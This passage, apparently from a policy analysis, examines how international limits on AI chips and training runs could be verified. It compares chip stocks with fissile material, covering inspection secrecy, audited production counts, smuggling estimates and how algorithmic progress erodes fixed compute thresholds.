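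Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. To check the size of a run, monitors might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did military work and how a company organised its training. AI would make this worse, because a system that can spot a violation in a set of records can also extract secrets from them. The inspected country would have to worry about what future systems might find in the same records. If it handed over less, opponents of the agreement could use the added doubt to demand more access.

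Daley proposes designing inspections for "filterability". Monitors would receive an answer about compliance separated from other information, and the inspected side could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this could work against a hostile government.

Asking for less sensitive information first is a partial answer. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring who owns which chips reveals much less than declaring how the owners use them, which would include models and code. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk. Iran's complaint that inspections helped its enemies choose targets suggests that some governments would still refuse.

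Production totals are probably the least sensitive information to disclose. Even so, China would learn little from an exact figure for Nvidia, while the United States would learn a great deal from one for Huawei. China would therefore give up more secrecy under identical terms and might want something in return.

The draft treaty would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often, though the proposal acknowledges that other countries might consider this unfair. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification and advises negotiators to avoid worst-case thinking. Doing so would reduce the access they need. Inspectors would need access to almost everything to rule out a secret cluster of 5,000 chips, but a cap on yearly production could be verified largely through factory counts if governments accepted some small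 undeclared clusters.

### Voluntary steps that would make a cut visible

A government or company that wanted others to notice a reduction could disclose information without waiting for a treaty. The US–China dialogue agreed in September 2026 includes no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Publishing production figures would be another such step.

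The most useful disclosure would be an audited count of how many chips of each model a company had made, sold, scrapped and kept in stock. Cambricon already publishes part of this. An auditor could compare the count with the company's purchases of dies, memory and packaging. Outsiders would no longer have to estimate prices, and a company couldn't hide a cut in production by selling from its stockpile.

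Growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for past output alone to make a moderate cut obvious, so the company would also have to announce a ceiling in advance. Suppose Nvidia promised to make no more than 8 million chips in a year, and the auditors' count had a standard error of 2 per cent. If observers accepted a false alarm one year in twenty, they could raise the alarm when the count was 3.3 per cent over the ceiling, and they would catch a true excess of 6.6 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. With an outside estimate that had a standard error of 10 per cent, the excess would have to reach 33 per cent to be caught as reliably.

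The ceiling should cover total computing capacity as well as the number of chips. Otherwise, the company could keep its promise and still add capacity by making fewer but faster chips. TSMC could help by publishing how much of its packaging capacity goes to AI chips. With that figure, outsiders could have told in 2026 whether the capacity Nvidia had reportedly stopped using for H200s was still being used to make AI chips.

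Data centre owners could also make a shutdown visible by letting the utility publish the building's meter readings, which would show power use falling month by month. But outsiders would have to visit to confirm that the chips were still there.

Rivals would also have to trust the auditors. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American firm's audit of Nvidia, and Washington would be equally wary of a Chinese firm's audit of Huawei. Specialists from both countries could agree beforehand on which records an auditor should examine and how large an error to tolerate. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts and urges governments to do the technical preparation now, even if an agreement seems unlikely.

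The draft treaty would rely on several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies to establish who owned what when it took effect. If companies preserved those records now, along with factory logs and serial numbers, later inspectors would have a much better starting figure for the stock of chips.

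## How far does the comparison between chips and fissile material hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for production, since AI chips and fissile material both come from a small number of specialised plants that inspectors could watch. It holds less well for stocks already produced, because an AI developer needs fewer chips every year to train a model of a given ability, while a modern warhead still needs about two-thirds as much plutonium as the Nagasaki bomb.

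### Point by point

The nuclear figures below come mainly from IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) and from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The figure for the chip stock's growth in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
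|---|---|---|
| Plants | About 40 for enrichment or reprocessing, some of them idle or not yet started | Fewer than 20 for advanced logic dies |
| Signature from outside | Krypton-85 from reprocessing and hot roofs at diffusion plants, but very little from centrifuges | Heat and power use when chips run, nothing when they are in storage |
| Unit of account | Kilograms of plutonium or uranium-235 | H100-equivalents, based on peak speeds |
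| Civilian demand | Mostly for reactor fuel | Nearly all sales |
| Lifetime | Plutonium-239 halves in about 24,000 years | 3 to 6 years |
| Growth of the stock | Slow; Russia's civilian plutonium grew by 2% in 2024 and Britain's not at all | Tripled in 2025 |
| Does the same amount stay equally useful? | Roughly; a warhead needs about a third less than in 1945 | No, it can do more each year |

Chip production is more concentrated than fissile material production. Kristensen and Korda list 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 countries and 17 reprocessing plants in nine, excluding a closed British site. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts this concentration among the main differences between the two fields. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage, though, because enrichment releases telltale particles that they can detect some distance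 away. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI.

Nuclear technology has a problem similar to the one critics often raise against the comparison, that chips have too many civilian uses. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that the same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The enrichment plants that Kristensen and Korda list have a capacity of about 65 million SWU a year, nearly all of it at civilian sites. At 210 SWU per kilogram, they could instead make about 310 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for some 12,000 warheads. Inspectors can tell the two uses of centrifuges apart by measuring the product, but they can't tell training from serving users by examining the chips, which are the same for both.

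Many more people also depend on AI chips than on fissile material. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running at the time, so the five used less than two-fifths of them. A cap on all AI chips would also affect the smaller developers, recommendation systems and scientific models that used the rest.

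### Eight kilograms of plutonium and 100,000 chips

One significant quantity of plutonium is a far smaller share of the world stock than a large cluster of chips is:

- 8 kg ÷ 570 tonnes of separated plutonium = 0.0014%
- 100,000 H100s ÷ 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 = 0.5%
- 100,000 H100s ÷ 45 million, the likely stock at the end of 2026 = 0.22%

On older estimates of the world stocks, the 8 kilograms of plutonium needed for one bomb was 0.0015 per cent of 550 tonnes, and 100,000 chips was 0.7 per cent of 15 million. On the latest figures, somebody hiding 100,000 chips would have to conceal a share of the world stock almost 160 times as large as somebody hiding plutonium for one bomb. The chips are also much bulkier than the plutonium, which fills less than half a litre as metal. Plutonium needs no electricity, while 100,000 H100s draw about 120 MW when they run.

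However, chips are easier to account for only if the error in the estimates is small compared with the amount that is dangerous. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 88 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons, plus or minus 8 tonnes, an error equal to 1,000 significant quantities. If Epoch AI's estimate of the world chip stock is off by 7 per cent, as its estimate for Nvidia was, the error at the end of 2026 will be about 3.15 million H100-equivalents, or 32 clusters of 100,000. By this measure, the error in outsiders' estimates of Russia's weapons plutonium is about thirty times the error in their estimates of the world's chip stock.

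Seven per cent may be optimistic, because estimates for other companies are less certain. For OpenAI alone, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The difference between the two ends of that range is equivalent to more than nine clusters of 100,000 H100s.

A bigger weakness is that the figure of 100,000 chips is arbitrary. Governments have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and sets its limit low as a precaution. If 5,000 chips were enough, the same error would amount to 630 dangerous clusters. If about 3,000 were enough, outsiders would know the chip stock no better than they know Russia's plutonium. At the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100s for unmonitored sites, the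 error would amount to almost 200,000 clusters.

Inspectors inside a facility have a clearer advantage with chips, because they can count them one by one, while the measurement error at a plant like Rokkasho amounts to ten significant quantities of fissile material a year. Chips are also easier to account for from outside, but only as long as it takes a lot of them to do something dangerous.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

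Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, matching a model that took *C* operations to train at the start takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year, even if everyone obeys it.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2 to 6, based on research from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), published in August, gives 3 to 60. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP, and the draft agreement would ban runs above 10^24. The table shows how soon a permitted run could match one ten times larger:

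| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what took 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The range is wide partly because results from individual models are noisy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and warns that this method can give absurd answers. If two models a month apart differed fivefold in the compute they needed, extrapolating would give a yearly improvement of 5^12-fold, or about 240 million-fold.

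Another difficulty is that some of the progress in algorithms may have come from growth in computing itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones, and the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If this is right, a limit on training runs would also slow the improvement in algorithms, because developers could not reach the scales where new methods help most.

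That would favour a fixed limit, but the evidence relies on extrapolation and stops in 2023, before AI had begun to speed up AI research. A threefold fall each year seems a reasonable assumption for planning, and is close to the 2.8-fold rate that Ho and colleagues measured in 2024. A government relying on a limit should still prepare for a faster fall.

Newer chips add to the problem when the limit applies to the number of chips or their power supply. If each year chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt and algorithms improve threefold, a data centre with a fixed power supply becomes 4.8 times as useful for training after one year and 23 times as useful after two. A limit in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but only roughly, because real performance can differ from the peak speeds Epoch AI uses for the conversion.

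The amount of plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon has changed far less. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, and analysts assume about 4 kg for a modern warhead, a reduction of about a third after eighty years of better design.

Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up, but a threshold of 16 H100s that fell threefold each year would drop below a single chip in about two and a half years. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

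The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would check for this research largely through interviews and whistleblowers, since counting chips would not detect it. A compute limit by itself is better suited to delaying AI development for a few years than for decades.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and that chips are easier to control than algorithms or data because they are physical. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used and scores on standard benchmarks. This correlation supports limiting compute at any one time, but a later model could still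 get the same score with less compute.

The chips are also hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training to uranium enrichment on these grounds, citing as an example Amazon's 960 MW data centre campus beside a nuclear power station, both easy to see. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) considers the two technologies "more different than alike" but calls it fortunate that both need physical inputs that only a few actors can obtain.

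Controls on production also apply before anyone has decided how to use the product. An inspector who counts every chip leaving a factory doesn't have to know how the buyer will use it. This is probably the best argument for the analogy, because the inspector doesn't have to distinguish training from serving users, which look very similar.

Baker provides the most detailed historical evidence, from non-proliferation treaties, American and Russian limits on weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, he found no known major failure of the strongest widely adopted monitoring system. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting.

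Baker concludes that the main obstacles to checking compliance with rules on large training runs could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators overcame. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could strengthen it quickly after a scare. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, starting with research reactors.

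He is optimistic about inspections and monitoring devices built into chips, so his view is little evidence of what outsiders could do alone. The record may also look better than it was, because undiscovered violations would not count as failures.

### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons to reject the analogy. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input that governments can reliably withhold, and its strategic value grows gradually. A slightly better AI model does not change a country's position in the world the way one crude bomb does.

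The argument about inputs is the most relevant to verification. AI Frontiers cites chip smuggling and expects Chinese firms to catch up eventually with today's leading manufacturers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise says that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

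How much smuggling matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of all the capacity sold. A world cap could tolerate a leak of that size, but it matters more for a limit on China, because the same chips made up about a third of China's capacity. Losing 3 per cent of the world's separated plutonium would mean losing 17 tonnes, or more than 2,000 significant quantities.

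If additional computing power adds value only gradually, a limit is harder to set because there is no obvious point at which computing becomes dangerous. But small violations are also less serious, so verification wouldn't need to be as precise as it is for plutonium. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could change this if it gave its creator a lasting lead. The analogy with the bomb would then be closer, and catching every violation would matter more.

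The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to apply the counting and capping of arms control to AI, which it describes as a general-purpose technology. In its view, countries are competing over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree to a cap, but a weaker reason to doubt that inspectors could check one, since chips and factories are among the easier things to count.

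In War on the Rocks, Daley finds the methods of arms control useful but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable, while a country that expects a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has little reason to hold back. He also compares computing with missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish, so satellites could monitor them. Biotechnology is much harder to monitor because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large training cluster is as easy to spot as a silo, but, as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

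Another objection is that even a perfect count of chips would not show how many copies of a dangerous model existed. A bomb uses up its plutonium, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) says that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts this as a limit of its own comparison between compute and uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the largest models run to terabytes, which may make theft somewhat easier to detect.

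Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that the differences can also be instructive. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A freeze on chip stocks could look much the same to China, which had only about a tenth of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

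The IAEA is also a more limited precedent than the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests. Less than a tenth of the world's 1,810 tonnes of plutonium and HEU is under safeguards or other monitoring, judging by IPFM figures. Most of the rest belongs to countries with nuclear weapons. A limit on AI would have to cover the United States and China from the start, and they are two of the countries that nuclear inspectors check least.

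### What carries over from the nuclear record

Unannounced halts in production are hard to recognise in both fields, because a plant can switch products and keep running, as China's uranium plants did. A delay in recognising a halt would matter more with chips, because the world's stock can more than double in a year. China's military plutonium stock was only about 3 tonnes and barely changing, so outsiders could take years to conclude that production for weapons had stopped, with less consequence.

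Interrupted monitoring would also do more damage with chips than with fissile material. IPFM thinks it unlikely that American inspectors still visit the 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium covered by the 1997 agreement, although the agreement apparently remains in force. The old figure is still a good guide to how much plutonium there should be, because Russia closed its last plutonium production reactor in 2010. Chip counts would go out of date much faster. If a country shut out chip inspectors for seventeen months, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors, and its chip stock grew at the pace expected for the world in 2026, the inspectors would return to find more than three times as many H100-equivalents.

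Unknown past production is the only problem that should fade over time for chips. Nobody knows to within 100 tonnes how much HEU the Soviet Union made, and most of what is left will outlast today's governments. Epoch AI, by contrast, expects AI chips to last only three to six years. The stock of chips is also growing so fast that those sold before 2025 will probably make up 15 per cent of the total by the end of 2026.

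Old chips could stay important for two reasons. If governments froze production, every chip missing from the first count would matter until it failed. Better algorithms would also make the chips that still worked more useful. Suppose somebody hid 100,000 H100s for five years and 90% of them failed. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, the remaining 10,000 could train a model that would have needed 2.4 million H100s when the chips were hidden.
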